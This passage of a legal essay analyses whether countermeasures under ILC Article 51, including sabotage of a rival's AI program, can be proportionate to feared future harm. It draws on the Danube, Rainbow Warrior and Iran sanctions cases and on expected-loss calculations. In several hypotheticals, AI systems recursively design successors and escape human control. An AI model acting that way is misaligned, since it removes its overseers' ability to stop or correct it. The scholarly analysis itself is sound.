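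A single wrong can also injure many states. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000) reports that James Crawford, the member in charge of the topic from 1997, proposed that each injured state could take countermeasures in proportion to its own injury. In comments the Commission published in 1998, Britain had already raised the problem that when a state breaks an obligation it owes to everyone, several others may respond while the state most affected does nothing or even consents to the breach. Article 51 contains no rule for adding their responses together, so ten countermeasures that are each moderate might be crushing in total.

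Gravity concerns the character of the wrong. The ILC mentions the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects. Suppose that two states each lose $5 million, one because a neighbour's customs officers misread a tariff schedule and the other because a neighbour deliberately jammed its air traffic control. The second state can justify a stronger response. A breach may also be grave partly because of the danger it creates, so a feared disaster might count towards gravity, but the ILC gives no example of this. It relates proportionality "primarily to the injury suffered", which suggests that gravity can affect how strong a response may be but cannot make up for the absence of an injury.

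The phrase "the rights in question" decided the Danube case, where the Court gave great weight to Hungary's right to share the river. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, points out that the Court never explained whether every unilateral act over a shared river would be disproportionate. The ILC's explanation of the phrase refers to the effect of "a wrongful act" on the rights of the responsible state. A state's wrongdoing seldom damages its own rights, so the ILC presumably meant the effect of the countermeasure. On that reading, a tribunal considers what the injured state lost through the breach and what the responsible state would lose through the countermeasure.

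The International Law Commission says a tribunal "may" consider the position of third states, but does not require it to. One government wanted the Articles to protect third states better, but the Commission's drafting committee replied that the Articles could not prohibit a countermeasure merely because it affected a third state. The third state would need a right of its own against the state taking the measure. If it has one, the state taking the measure cannot use the countermeasures defence against it, however proportionate the measure is toward the wrongdoer.

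### How the wording changed

Article 51 took more than fifteen years to draft. Willem Riphagen, an arbitrator in the 1978 case, later became the ILC's special rapporteur on state responsibility. In 1985 he proposed banning countermeasures whose effects were manifestly disproportionate to the seriousness of the wrong, a standard close to the one his tribunal had used. In 1992 his successor, Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, left out "manifestly" and referred to the effects of the wrong as well as its gravity.

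The ILC's complete draft of 1996 followed Arangio-Ruiz in requiring that countermeasures not be "out of proportion" to the degree of gravity of the wrongful act and its effects on the injured state. The wording was negative, but the ILC read it strictly. It wrote in its commentary at the time that even a slightly disproportionate countermeasure should be unlawful, because any leeway might lead to abuse.

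The United States objected to this reading. In *Draft Articles on State Responsibility* (1997), the US State Department argued that the Naulilaa and 1978 awards had condemned only plainly excessive measures, and that proportionality was a matter of approximation. It also thought the draft overemphasized gravity, which it considered vague.

Other governments thought the draft too lax. Crawford told the International Law Commission in July 2000 that they disliked its "sort of double negative", and that the International Court had since expressed the same idea positively. He wanted clearer wording to show that proportionality was a key requirement of lawfulness. The Court's formula had mentioned the rights in question but not gravity. The Commission put gravity back despite the American objection, and this is the final article's one substantial addition to the Court's formula.

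The ILC explained that a negative formula might allow "too much latitude" in an area where there was concern about abuse, and that lawyers normally state proportionality in positive terms in other areas, such as the law of self-defence. Christian Tams thought the change to a positive formula was marginal (Tams (2002), in *All's Well That Ends Well*), whereas Chatham House considers that Article 51 requires a closer match and leaves injured states less freedom.

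The difference would be clearest in a middling case, such as a state that suffers a $10 million injury and responds with a measure that costs the wrongdoer $25 million. Hardly anyone would call this out of all proportion. A tribunal asking whether it was clearly disproportionate might hesitate and, if the evidence was thin, let the measure stand, as happened in 1978. Under Article 51, the state has to show that the two figures correspond in some way, so it will probably need a serious breach or an important right to account for the other $15 million. A state that wants latitude prefers the negative formula because doubts then tend to work in its favour.

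Article 51 also partly replaces a ban in the 1996 draft on extreme economic or political coercion designed to endanger a state's territorial integrity or political independence. The ILC removed the ban because state practice did not support it and, as Tams recounts, because the proportionality test seemed to protect the responsible state well enough. If a state set out to cripple a rival's technology industry without using force, much of the rival's protection under the final Articles would depend on how strictly a tribunal applied the word "commensurate", rather than on a specific prohibition.

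### Injury or inducement

Some governments doubted whether countermeasures should be measured against the injury. Suppose State B earns $100 million a year by breaking a treaty, and the breach costs State A $10 million. If A may impose only about $10 million in losses, B still keeps most of its gain and has little reason to stop. On the alternative view, A may impose losses greater than its injury if that is necessary to make B comply.

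The fullest defence of this view is in the US State Department's comments, which describe two traditions. Robert Phillimore in 1885 and Hersch Lauterpacht in 1952 measured a response by the pressure needed to obtain redress, while the Naulilaa and 1978 tribunals compared it with the original wrong. The United States wanted the ILC to recognize both traditions but gave priority to the first. It wrote that proportionality meant "principally" that a state should tailor its measures to induce compliance, and that this might sometimes require a response greater than the wrong. It relied on the French lawyer Elisabeth Zoller, who held that the test connects the means with their purpose, which is to restore the situation before the breach.

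The Americans accepted that the response should help resolve the dispute without escalating it, and that the comparison should include the importance of the principle at stake. They objected to measuring the response only against the wrong already committed.

Chatham House lists Ireland and Japan among the governments that also wanted the proportionality assessment to consider a countermeasure's purpose, and adds Cameroon, Cyprus and Jordan in a footnote. Not all of them necessarily wanted states to have more freedom to respond. In comments that the International Law Commission published in 1998, Ireland asked for an explicit statement that countermeasures could not be punitive. A state with that concern may use purpose to reject a response meant only as retaliation, even if the response is no larger than the injury.

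The same idea has returned in discussions of cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of how international law applies in cyberspace, seems to endorse it. The manual cites the ILC's commentary and a book by Crawford, but Chatham House finds that the cited passages support the opposite view. Denmark also appears to endorse the idea in its position paper on cyberspace. But in 1998, speaking for the Nordic countries, Denmark wanted measures to be in proportion to the gravity of the wrong and its effects, and did not mention what might be needed to secure compliance.

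Austria went furthest, suggesting in 1992 that necessity should replace proportionality as the "true criterion" to keep countermeasures from becoming punitive. A state would then ask only whether it needed to respond so strongly, without comparing its response with the injury.

The ILC rejected the idea that a countermeasure is lawful simply because it is needed to secure compliance. It accepted that proportionality is connected to purpose, since a clearly disproportionate measure may reveal an intention to punish. But it called proportionality "a limitation even on measures which may be justified" by their purpose, with a function "partly independent" of whether the measure was needed to secure compliance. A countermeasure can therefore be unlawful even if it is the only one that would work. In two 2009 decisions on American cotton subsidies, WTO arbitrators noted the same general distinction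 in the Articles between the purpose of countermeasures and their permissible level.

Chatham House says that necessity concerns whether a state needs to take countermeasures at all, while proportionality concerns how far it may go. The United States drew a similar distinction but treated the choice of means as a question of proportionality, asking whether the particular measure was necessary to induce compliance. Chatham House fears that this approach would legitimize excessive or punitive measures and make disputes more likely to escalate.

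That fear seems justified, because a test based only on what would induce compliance makes the limit depend on how stubborn the wrongdoing state is. A state that holds out against trade restrictions for a year exposes itself to much harsher measures than one that gives way after a week, even if the breach is the same. A government that thinks its survival depends on its AI program would probably yield only to extreme pressure, so this test could allow extreme pressure against it. If no pressure would make it yield, the test allows none, because a countermeasure that cannot induce compliance has no lawful purpose.

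The ILC has the better reading of Article 51 itself. Inducing compliance is a separate condition, in Article 49, and the ILC kept injury as the measure in Article 51 after governments had argued for inducement. This reading does not resolve the example of the profitable breach. Gravity and the importance of the principle would let State A impose somewhat more than $10 million on State B, but probably not $100 million. The ILC in effect accepted that some injured states would have too little leverage, so that others could not take too much. A government that prefers inducement can still argue that customary law is looser than the ILC's text, although only a small group of states would support that view.

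### What the limit is for

Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, argues that where international institutions are too weak to act against wrongdoers themselves, they must at least allow the wronged party to do so and keep its response within set limits (Franck, in *Proportionality in International Law*). This favours a standard such as injury, which an outsider can check. If the limit depended on how much pressure the injured state thought it needed, that state would largely set its own limit.

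In *On Proportionality of Countermeasures in International Law*, Franck (2008) surveyed wars, trade disputes and restrictions on human rights, and found that repeated use had removed much of the proportionality principle's vagueness. This is more convincing for trade, where WTO arbitrators regularly set the level of retaliation, than for countermeasures in general, for which the ILC's commentary to Article 51 relies on three decisions spread over almost seventy years.

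Enzo Cannizzaro doubts that one test of proportionality fits every countermeasure. In his view, a rough match between injury and response suits normative countermeasures like the American one of 1978. When a state instead wants to force the other to perform its obligations, he thinks a tribunal should first ask whether that aim is reasonable in the circumstances, and then whether the means suit it. His approach explains why tribunals have used such different language. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on how the tribunal describes the aim, and a government planning sabotage would have good reason to describe its aim in favorable terms.

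The result in *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007) depended on the purpose of the countermeasure. Two sweetener producers challenged the same Mexican tax as in the Corn Products case, and Mexico said the tax was meant to make the United States comply with its obligations under the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to the summary published with the ILC's commentary, the tribunal quoted Article 51 and the passage in which the ILC links proportionality to purpose. It then found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued its aim by other measures that did not impair the protection of foreign investors.

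The tribunal thus asked much the same question as the United States had recommended ten years earlier, whether the particular measure was necessary, and ruled against Mexico on it. Article 51 does not expressly require a state to choose the least harmful means. Mexico might have had a stronger case if the tribunal had looked only at the size of its injury. This matters for governments that favour inducement because it would give them more room, since a tribunal that considers purpose may ask what else they could have tried. A state that disabled a rival's data center would have to explain why trade measures or freezing a payment would not have worked.

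### The comparison with self-defence

The inducement view resembles the law of self-defence, where a state may do what is necessary to stop an attack. Roberto Ago, another of the ILC's rapporteurs, wrote in 1980 that a defender might have to use more force than the attacker to halt and repel the attack. On his account, the result the defender had to achieve was what mattered. If an invading army of 10,000 holds a strong position, the defender may need 30,000 soldiers to dislodge it, and no sensible rule would limit the defender to 10,000.

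Courts have still considered the size of the attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice examined an American operation in April 1988 that hit two Iranian oil platforms and two frigates. The United States launched it after a mine badly damaged one of its warships without killing anyone. The Court compared the whole operation with the mining of one ship and found the operation disproportionate. It did not rely only on what might have been necessary to prevent further mining, so even in self-defence a state cannot count on a purely forward-looking test.

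Russell Buchan, a specialist in international law and cyberspace, has argued that self-defence can justify non-forcible measures as well as armed force. If a state under attack may bomb the attacker's air bases, it would be strange if it could not also freeze the attacker's assets or interfere with its computer networks. The ILC's article on self-defence refers to "an act" that is a lawful measure of self-defence, without saying that the act must involve force.

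If Buchan is right, a state under attack could measure its cyber operation by what was needed to end the attack and would not have to match it to an injury under Article 51. This would help a state that expected its losses to grow quickly. But the state could respond this way only to an armed attack or, in the view of many governments, one that is about to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja's description of MAIM as self-defence would therefore need a separate argument that a bid for AI dominance is an armed attack.

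### A small breach and a feared disaster

Suppose that States A and B have a treaty under which each must give the other 60 days' notice before it trains an AI system above a certain size. B starts training without notice, and A fears that nobody will be able to control the resulting system. A could respond by no longer giving notice of its own training runs, or by carrying out a cyber operation that halts B's training for three months and costs B $500 million. Assume that the operation would not count as force.

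If proportionality is measured against the injury, the relevant loss is the 60 days in which A could have asked questions and taken precautions. The breach is fairly grave because the notice rule protects safety. Withholding A's own notices in response would easily be proportionate. The cyber operation would almost certainly be disproportionate, unless A could count the disaster itself as part of its injury.

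If proportionality is judged by what it takes to induce compliance, A may take stronger measures when milder ones have no effect, perhaps even the cyber operation. But the treaty entitles A only to a warning, so B complies by giving notice and making amends for the delay. A must then stop, even though it wants to prevent the disaster and B may continue training that is as dangerous as before.

A cannot use the self-defence standard here, because a missing notice is not an armed attack, and neither, on any ordinary understanding, is training a system that might later escape control. That standard would suit A's aim best, since it would measure the response against what was needed to remove the danger.

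Now suppose the treaty bans training above that size altogether. B can comply only by stopping, so on the inducement view A could disrupt the training for as long as B persisted, provided nothing milder would work. On the ILC's view, A's position improves much less. B has broken a more important rule, which makes the breach graver, but A has still suffered no damage beyond the breach itself.

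## Whether harm that has not happened can be an injury suffered

Article 51 refers to the injury "suffered", in the past tense. A feared disaster has not happened yet, whether or not a treaty bans the training that might cause it. Lawyers could offer several arguments for counting the future harm when comparing a countermeasure with the injury, but they would have to reconcile each one with the rule that a countermeasure responds to a wrong already committed.

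### The wrong must come first

In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice's first condition for a countermeasure was that it "must be taken in response to a previous international wrongful act of another State" (paragraph 83). Governments already held this view when they prepared to codify the law at The Hague in 1930. All those that addressed the point thought a reprisal required a prior wrong, according to the ILC's commentary in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012).

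The Court called Hungary's notice terminating the 1977 treaty "premature" because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty. It added that Hungary had suffered no injury from Czechoslovak acts either when it gave notice or when the notice took effect. Hungary gave notice on 19 May 1992, effective six days later, because Czechoslovakia would not suspend work on its plan to divert the Danube. Hungary had good reason to expect the diversion, though. Construction had been under way for six months, and in April the Czechoslovak prime minister had written that there was still time for an agreement before the river was dammed, which he expected by the end of October. Czechoslovakia dammed it that month.

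This part of the judgment concerned the law of treaties, which lets a state end a treaty after a material breach. Hungary's own earlier breaches also counted against it. But countermeasures also require a prior breach, and it is hard to see why Hungary would have been injured for the purpose of taking countermeasures if it was not injured for the purpose of ending the treaty. Its fear was about as well founded as such fears can be, because the other government had announced what it would do, given a date and built much of what it needed. A state worried about a rival's AI program will usually know far less about its rival's plans than Hungary did.

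### Building and training as preparation

Hungary had protested in 1991 that the works themselves broke the treaty. The Court disagreed in paragraph 79, reasoning that construction did not "predetermine the final decision to be taken" because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the works. It added that preparation often precedes a wrongful act and should not be confused with it.

The ILC relies on this passage in its commentary on Article 14, which covers when a breach occurs, but does not derive a general test from it. Where preparation ends and breach begins depends on the facts and the rule in question. Some rules prohibit early steps. For example, the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force, and the Genocide Convention bans conspiracy and attempt. A state can breach some obligations merely by passing a conflicting law, but others only when its officials apply the law.

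Calling a data center or a training run preparation therefore requires naming the wrongful act it prepares for. If the fear is a strategic monopoly, that act might be using superior AI to threaten force or coerce another government. A data center is much further from such an act than the works on the Danube were from the diversion, because those works served mainly to divert the river, while a data center can also run medical research and customer service. A government could also acquire the most powerful AI and never threaten anyone with it. On the Court's reasoning, construction and training would at this stage be at most lawful preparation.

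Loss of control fits the pattern less well, because there may be no later human decision to wait for. Suppose a company starts a process in which AI systems design their successors, and after three weeks nobody can stop it. A state could argue that starting the process, unlike the construction on the Danube, predetermined the outcome, and that the wrong was complete once the process began.

This is the most useful argument a would-be saboteur can take from paragraph 79, but it would be difficult to prove in time. While engineers can still halt the process, it resembles the unfinished dam, and once they cannot, sabotage may no longer help. The argument also establishes only when a wrong occurs, not which rule makes the conduct wrong. Czechoslovakia's diversion broke a treaty, and starting a dangerous process breaks international law only if some obligation forbids it. If a treaty bans the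 training run itself, State A does not need the argument, because the run is already a breach.

The doctrine of anticipatory breach in national contract law looks more promising. In many legal systems, if a supplier definitely refuses in March to make a delivery due in June, the buyer can end the contract and sue at once. The ILC thought that international law had no apparent equivalent, but it pointed out that a state commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds, which can happen before performance is due. If B publicly renounced a ban on large training runs, A could therefore have a breach to respond to before B had trained anything. This would not help A if B kept its plan to break the ban secret.

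### Duties to prevent a disaster

Another argument is that the rival has a duty to prevent the catastrophe and is already neglecting it. The difficulty is that, under Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event "when the event occurs". Such obligations normally require reasonable efforts rather than success. The ILC's example is the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which Canada was in breach for as long as fumes from a Canadian smelter drifted into the United States.

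In 2007 the International Court of Justice applied Article 14(3) to genocide, in a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina had brought against Serbia. In the main passage, which the United Nations volume reproduces, the Court held that a state must act as soon as it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, using whatever means it has that are likely to deter those responsible. But the state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. If it does nothing and no genocide occurs, it "cannot be held responsible" afterwards.

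If a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe worked in the same way, countermeasures would be almost useless for preventing one. A state that feared a catastrophe could take them only after it happened, when there might be nothing left to save. The state could protest beforehand, perhaps rightly, that its rival was ignoring an obligation, but it could not yet treat the neglect as a completed wrong.

Other duties require a state to take care and do not depend on a particular outcome. The ILC says in its commentary on Article 31 that the failure to take necessary precautions matters in some cases even if no harm follows. A state can breach such a duty on the day it neglects the precaution. In the ILC's view, what counts as a breach depends on the obligation, so two duties that both aim to prevent accidents can have different consequences for a state that wants to respond early.

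Costa Rica built a road beside the San Juan River, near its border with Nicaragua, without first assessing the environmental effects. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that this breached Costa Rica's duty to carry out an assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. The Court declared that Costa Rica had acted wrongfully, and considered the declaration sufficient satisfaction for the breach.

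The Court considered similar questions in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It advised that states must use due diligence, to a stringent standard, to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state is responsible for a wrongful act attributable to it whether or not the act causes harm, but another state claiming reparation must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that act and its injury. The Court also found that the wrongful act is a state's failure to meet its obligations to protect the climate, not the emissions as such.

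The advisory opinion does not bind states, but it is good authority for the view that a government can break the law by supervising carelessly, before anyone can trace damage to that carelessness. A state worried about AI could use the opinion to argue that a reckless AI program is already unlawful, if it can identify a comparable duty of care. It would still have to address differences in the evidence, because the Court was discussing a process that was already under way and that scientists largely agreed about, whereas researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and what would cause it.

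The opinion can be reconciled with the genocide judgment. A state breaches a duty of careful conduct by being careless, but it breaches a duty to prevent a specified event only if the event also happens. Much of the argument over an AI program would be about which kind of duty applied. Even if A won that argument, it would have established a breach without damage, and Article 51 would still require its countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury.

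In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the duty not to damage a neighbour's environment had developed, through the precautionary principle, into a duty of prevention owed to all states. It said this duty forced it to end the treaty once Czechoslovakia refused to stop work. The International Court of Justice did not accept this as a ground for ending the treaty. It held that the two governments had to bring new environmental standards into the project by negotiation, which required them to discuss "actual and potential environmental risks" in good faith.

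### How large an injury is without damage

Because Article 31 defines injury to include moral as well as material damage, a state that has lost no money may still have an injury to weigh. The ILC explains that material damage can be assessed in financial terms, and that moral damage includes personal suffering and affront. The ILC excludes the "merely abstract concerns" of a state that the breach does not individually affect. A government's general dislike of a rival's recklessness would therefore not count as an injury, although the government might still be entitled to demand compliance with obligations owed to every state.

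The *Rainbow Warrior* case gives an idea of the scale of remedy for a non-material injury. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand imprisoned two of the agents, then transferred them under an agreement that they would spend three years on Hao, a French island in the Pacific. France brought both back to Paris early and failed to return them to Hao. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal found that this had caused New Zealand damage "of a moral, political and legal nature" by affronting its dignity and that of its highest authorities. The tribunal publicly declared that France had broken its obligations and recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendship between the two countries.

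New Zealand received mainly a declaration, even though the breach was deliberate and the agreement had been made after a killing on its territory. Reparation and countermeasures serve different purposes, so the remedy is only a rough guide to the countermeasures New Zealand could have taken. But it suggests that a tribunal would start from a modest figure if State B merely withheld a notice or skipped a safety assessment.

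One passage in the International Law Commission's commentary seems to give more support to the view that harm that has not happened can be an injury. The Commission gives the examples of a state that fishes in the closed season, exceeds an emissions limit or takes too much water from a river. It says the damage from such a breach "may be distant, contingent or uncertain", yet states accept immediate and unconditional commitments because of their long-term mutual interest. The Commission defines injury broadly for that reason.

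The ILC was explaining why a state cannot excuse a breach by showing that nobody has yet lost anything. It did not say that the other party may treat every possible loss as though it had occurred, although lawyers for A might read it as permission to count the uncertain damage itself. A could better argue that the rule protected it and that losing this protection is a present loss. If two farmers share a water tank for fighting fires and one of them drains it, the other is worse off that evening even if neither farm ever burns. This gives A an injury it has already suffered, but that injury is the loss of protection, not the possible catastrophe, so A would have to show what the protection was worth.

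Causation rules also limit what A can claim, because tribunals exclude losses that are too remote. The Trail Smelter arbitrators refused to compensate for damage they considered "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". The ILC lists directness, foreseeability and proximity as tests, and says it may also matter whether the harm is of the kind the broken rule was meant to prevent. That factor would help A if a treaty existed specifically to prevent loss of control. But tribunals developed these tests to decide which consequences of a wrong a state must pay for, and the tests offer little guidance on harm that may never happen.

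Slovakia defended Variant C partly by arguing that a state facing another's breach has a duty to limit the damage, and that leaving the power project unfinished would have been enormously expensive. The Court replied that such a principle might reduce the compensation owed to a state that let its losses grow, but "could not, on the other hand, justify an otherwise wrongful act." A state that disables a rival's servers therefore cannot rely on damage limitation as a separate defence, even if the precaution seems sensible.

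Once a breach has occurred, the injured state can make demands about the future. Under Article 30, if the circumstances require it, the wrongdoer must offer assurances or guarantees that it will not repeat the wrong. The Trail Smelter tribunal even prescribed operating measures to prevent further serious fumes. State A could thus ask B to accept inspections or install a shutdown procedure after an unlawful training run. According to Chatham House, lawyers have questioned whether a state may use countermeasures to obtain such guarantees, and the ILC answered that it depends on whether the measures are proportionate to the injury suffered. A can therefore base its demands on the harm it fears, but its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury it has already suffered.

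### The argument for anticipatory countermeasures

Some specialists in cyber operations want to change the rule. Corn and Jensen (2018), in *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, argue that the restrictions on countermeasures, including the ban on anticipatory ones, are unrealistic for cyber operations and much tighter than those on self-defence. This gives a government that wants more freedom a reason to describe a hostile operation as an armed attack and respond with force. Corn and Jensen think that if the law allowed earlier countermeasures, states could prevent illegal acts by milder and more proportionate means.

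The comparison depends on how early a state may use force in self-defence. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* defines anticipatory self-defence as force used to halt an imminent armed attack, and notes that writers use the term in several ways. The British government endorsed this right in the House of Lords in 2004. If State A may bomb an airfield because an attack is about to begin, it seems strange that A must wait for a lesser operation to begin before blocking the server involved.

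The reason for the difference is that armed attacks are rare and exceptionally dangerous, whereas states can commit countless smaller wrongs, from breaking a tariff agreement to interfering with a satellite signal. If states could answer every expected breach by committing one first, they would have many more occasions to act on mistaken forecasts. Two suspicious states could also each claim to be responding to a breach they expected from the other. That danger would be acute under MAIM, where states openly threaten sabotage, because a rival could cite the threat as grounds for disabling the would-be saboteur's networks first.

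*Tallinn Manual 2.0* rejects anticipatory countermeasures on the ground that countermeasures are reactive. Ashley Deeks, an American specialist in international law, is more open to them in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*. She notes that the speed of cyber operations has led some commentators to favour a limited right to act first, and suggests that states may be unwilling to let an adversary complete an unlawful operation just to justify a late response. She also warns that the target may see an anticipatory countermeasure as a fresh violation, since from its point of view nothing has happened yet.

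When Deeks wrote, no government had explicitly endorsed countermeasures against a wrong that had not yet occurred, though several had loosened other conditions. Britain and France had rejected an absolute duty to give notice, and Estonia's president had said in 2019 that states could take countermeasures to support a victim. In March 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that countermeasures could not be used unless the department could establish a wrongful act attributable to a state in the time it had to respond. By 2024, according to Chatham House, at least five governments, including those of the United States and Britain, accepted that an urgent cyber countermeasure might not need a prior demand. That is a smaller change, because a state that skips the demand is still responding to a wrong.

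Chatham House keeps the rule that countermeasures must follow a breach, even in cyberspace, but makes one allowance for operations so fast and closely connected that they form a single wrong. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, for example, many computers flood a website with traffic. Once the first waves have arrived, the victim may be able to treat the next one as part of the same continuing act, depending on whether the same state is responsible for the operations and how closely they are linked in time and cause.

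The allowance covers a series of training runs only if the earlier runs were unlawful, because it extends a wrong that has already begun. It does not cover a series that began lawfully, even though one state may be behind all the runs and each model may help to build the next. If a treaty banned the earlier runs, A could respond to them without waiting for the next one. Even then, the feared disaster would be a consequence of the series, not simply the next run in it.

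The ILC's rule on composite acts has a similar limit. Some wrongs, such as apartheid or systematic discrimination, consist of many acts that are unlawful when taken together. Under Article 15, the breach occurs only when enough of these acts have accumulated, though a tribunal then dates it back to the first. Until then, the status of the first act is "equivocal", in the ILC's word, and a state cannot treat it as the completed wrong just because it expects the rest to follow.

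Deeks's essay gives an example of a countermeasure against a series of attacks that has begun and is expected to continue. She imagines that Russian military intelligence planted malware in the voter rolls of 20 North Carolina counties in 2016 and stopped 20,000 people from voting. The attacks continued through the 2018 elections, and Russia planned more aggressive ones for 2020. Deeks suggests that the United States could temporarily disable a server that handled Russian Foreign Ministry communications. The plans for 2020 help explain why the United States would act, but she judges proportionality by comparing the disabled server with the harm already inflicted on American elections.

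Relaxing the prior-breach rule would still leave a problem under Article 51, which requires countermeasures to be commensurate with the injury suffered. If a state acts before any wrong has occurred, it has suffered no injury, so no countermeasure can be commensurate. Advocates of anticipatory countermeasures would need to replace the injury suffered with something like the injury threatened, and to say how sure a state must be of the threat. The forthcoming act would also still have to be unlawful, so even this looser doctrine would not cover a catastrophic accident in a program that breaks no rule.

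### Sanctions on Iran

Governments have put heavy economic pressure on Iran because of a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. In September 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear material and activities it was required to declare. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, but Iran continued. In November 2011 the IAEA reported credible information that Iran had worked on technology relevant to a nuclear bomb.

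In January 2012 the European Union agreed to ban imports of Iranian oil and freeze assets of Iran's central bank. These measures went further than the Security Council had required. The United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they did certain business with the Iranian central bank. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012.

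The sanctions followed Iran's breaches, which is the conventional sequence. But those breaches, such as undeclared centrifuges, had caused the countries imposing sanctions little or no measurable loss. The breaches were serious because Iran might build a nuclear bomb if they continued, so the feared harm entered the proportionality assessment as part of the gravity of the wrong.

The European Union called its sanctions on Iran "restrictive measures" and said they were aimed at the funding of the nuclear program. It did not formally defend them as countermeasures, and some may not have needed that defense. Iran was not a member of the WTO, so a refusal to buy its oil could have been mere retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. The freeze on central bank assets was harder to defend, because such assets usually have some immunity under international law. When Iran sued the United States over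 the sanctions it restored in 2018, the United States relied on the exceptions for nuclear materials and essential security interests in a 1955 treaty between the two countries. A state that can use such an exception does not have to show that its measures are proportionate to an injury.

Lawyers who analyse the European sanctions as countermeasures therefore have to construct much of the defence themselves, and they have disagreed about whether it succeeds. The sanctions look plainly excessive if only financial losses are compared. They are easier to defend if one also considers the importance of the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, the years of non-compliance and Iran's defiance of the Security Council. Critics can reply that the Council had already decided how much pressure was appropriate, and Russia and China objected to sanctions beyond those it had approved. It is also doubtful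 whether European states were injured states, since Iran owed its nuclear obligations to many countries. The ILC calls countermeasures by states that are not themselves injured "controversial" and the practice "embryonic".

The Iranian case is reasonable evidence that governments treat a proven breach as more serious when they fear it could lead to disaster. It is weak evidence about Article 51, because the governments concerned did not argue their case in those terms and no international court has judged the 2012 sanctions as countermeasures. Those governments could also rely on findings from an international inspectorate and years of Security Council orders. A government citing Iran as a precedent for acting against an AI program would first need an equivalent of the IAEA's 2005 decision, with a specific obligation and evidence that the rival had broken it.

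## Whether the size of a catastrophe can make up for its uncertainty

A state that sabotages a rival's AI program can probably show only a small injury, such as the rival's failure to give notice or carry out a safety assessment. It could argue that the breach also exposed it to a possible catastrophe, and that this exposure is already a loss. It could measure that loss by multiplying the size of the catastrophe by its probability, which gives what economists call the expected loss. If tribunals accepted expected loss as an injury, a state could justify a strong response to a very unlikely disaster, provided the disaster was big enough.

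### The argument from expected loss

Suppose that State A fears a disaster in State B's AI program. The disaster would cost $110 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, and A puts the chance of it at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is therefore $11 billion. A cyber operation that stopped the program would cost B $10 billion, which is less, so on this reasoning the operation is proportionate. (These figures are invented, as are those in the later examples.)

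Governments reason in much the same way about other dangers, taking precautions before the harm occurs. The Netherlands long required the sea defences of its most populous provinces to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years.

States that must ignore each small risk can end up ignoring a large combined risk. If the world had 10,000 AI programs, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster, the expected number of disasters would be one. A state that had to treat each program as harmless until something went wrong could never act in time to prevent a disaster.

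The best argument for counting expected loss is that reparation may be impossible after a catastrophe. The law can normally require a state to wait until it has been injured because the state can claim reparation afterwards. If B's program kills everyone, or leaves B in permanent control of A, no court will ever award A anything. On this view, the past tense of "injury suffered" suits disputes over ships and air routes, and a tribunal should read it more generously when waiting would destroy the injured state. This is a serious reason to change the law, but the $11 billion in the example is the wrong figure even for a tribunal that accepts the argument.

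### What the sabotage would change

The $11 billion is the whole expected loss, whereas A can take credit only for the part that its operation prevents. It must also subtract any new danger that the operation creates. The sabotage is worth its cost only if

(p − q) × L − r × W > D

where p is the chance of disaster without the sabotage, q is the chance with it, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. The operation also adds a chance r of a conflict that would cost W, and it does damage D to the rival.

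In the example, p is 10 in 100,000. Suppose the operation delays B's program by six months, engineers use the time to improve their safeguards, and the chance of disaster falls to 8 in 100,000. The operation has then prevented an expected loss of $2.2 billion, well short of the $10 billion in damage. To prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, it would have to remove about 91 per cent of the risk, which a delay alone is unlikely to do.

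B will probably react. If it rebuilds in secret and skips tests to recover the lost time, the chance of disaster might go back up to 9 in 100,000, and A would have prevented an expected loss of only $1.1 billion. If the operation also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a conflict that costs $5 trillion, it adds an expected loss of $5 billion. A would then have made the world worse off by $3.9 billion on average, not counting the damage to B.

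Different assumptions would favour A. If the operation ended B's program for good and B did nothing in return, A could claim nearly the full $11 billion. The result therefore depends on forecasts about B's behaviour as well as about AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as one each party makes while another faces the same choice. Sabotage would change that choice for B, which might start sooner because it expected a second attack.

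B can do the same calculation about A. With its own program disabled, B may fear that A will build superintelligence first and dictate terms. If B puts the loss at $110 trillion and the chance at 1 in 10,000, its expected loss is $11 billion, and it can claim a right to wreck $10 billion worth of A's data centers. The prior-breach rule normally prevents this kind of exchange, and a lawful countermeasure gives its target no right to retaliate. But expected loss doesn't determine which state is the victim. If anything, B has the better claim, because A's operation has already happened and B can measure the damage.

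The exchange would also spread beyond two states, because a country with no AI program of its own would suffer from a global disaster too and could make the same claim against both A and B. If 50 governments each did B $10 billion of damage, they would do $500 billion of damage to prevent a single expected loss of $11 billion, because each would have counted the whole loss as its own. To avoid this, each state would have to claim only its own part of the loss, a limit that Crawford's proposal that each injured state respond in proportion to its own injury also supports. A state with a quarter of world output would then have an expected loss of $2.75 billion.

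### Losses without a limit

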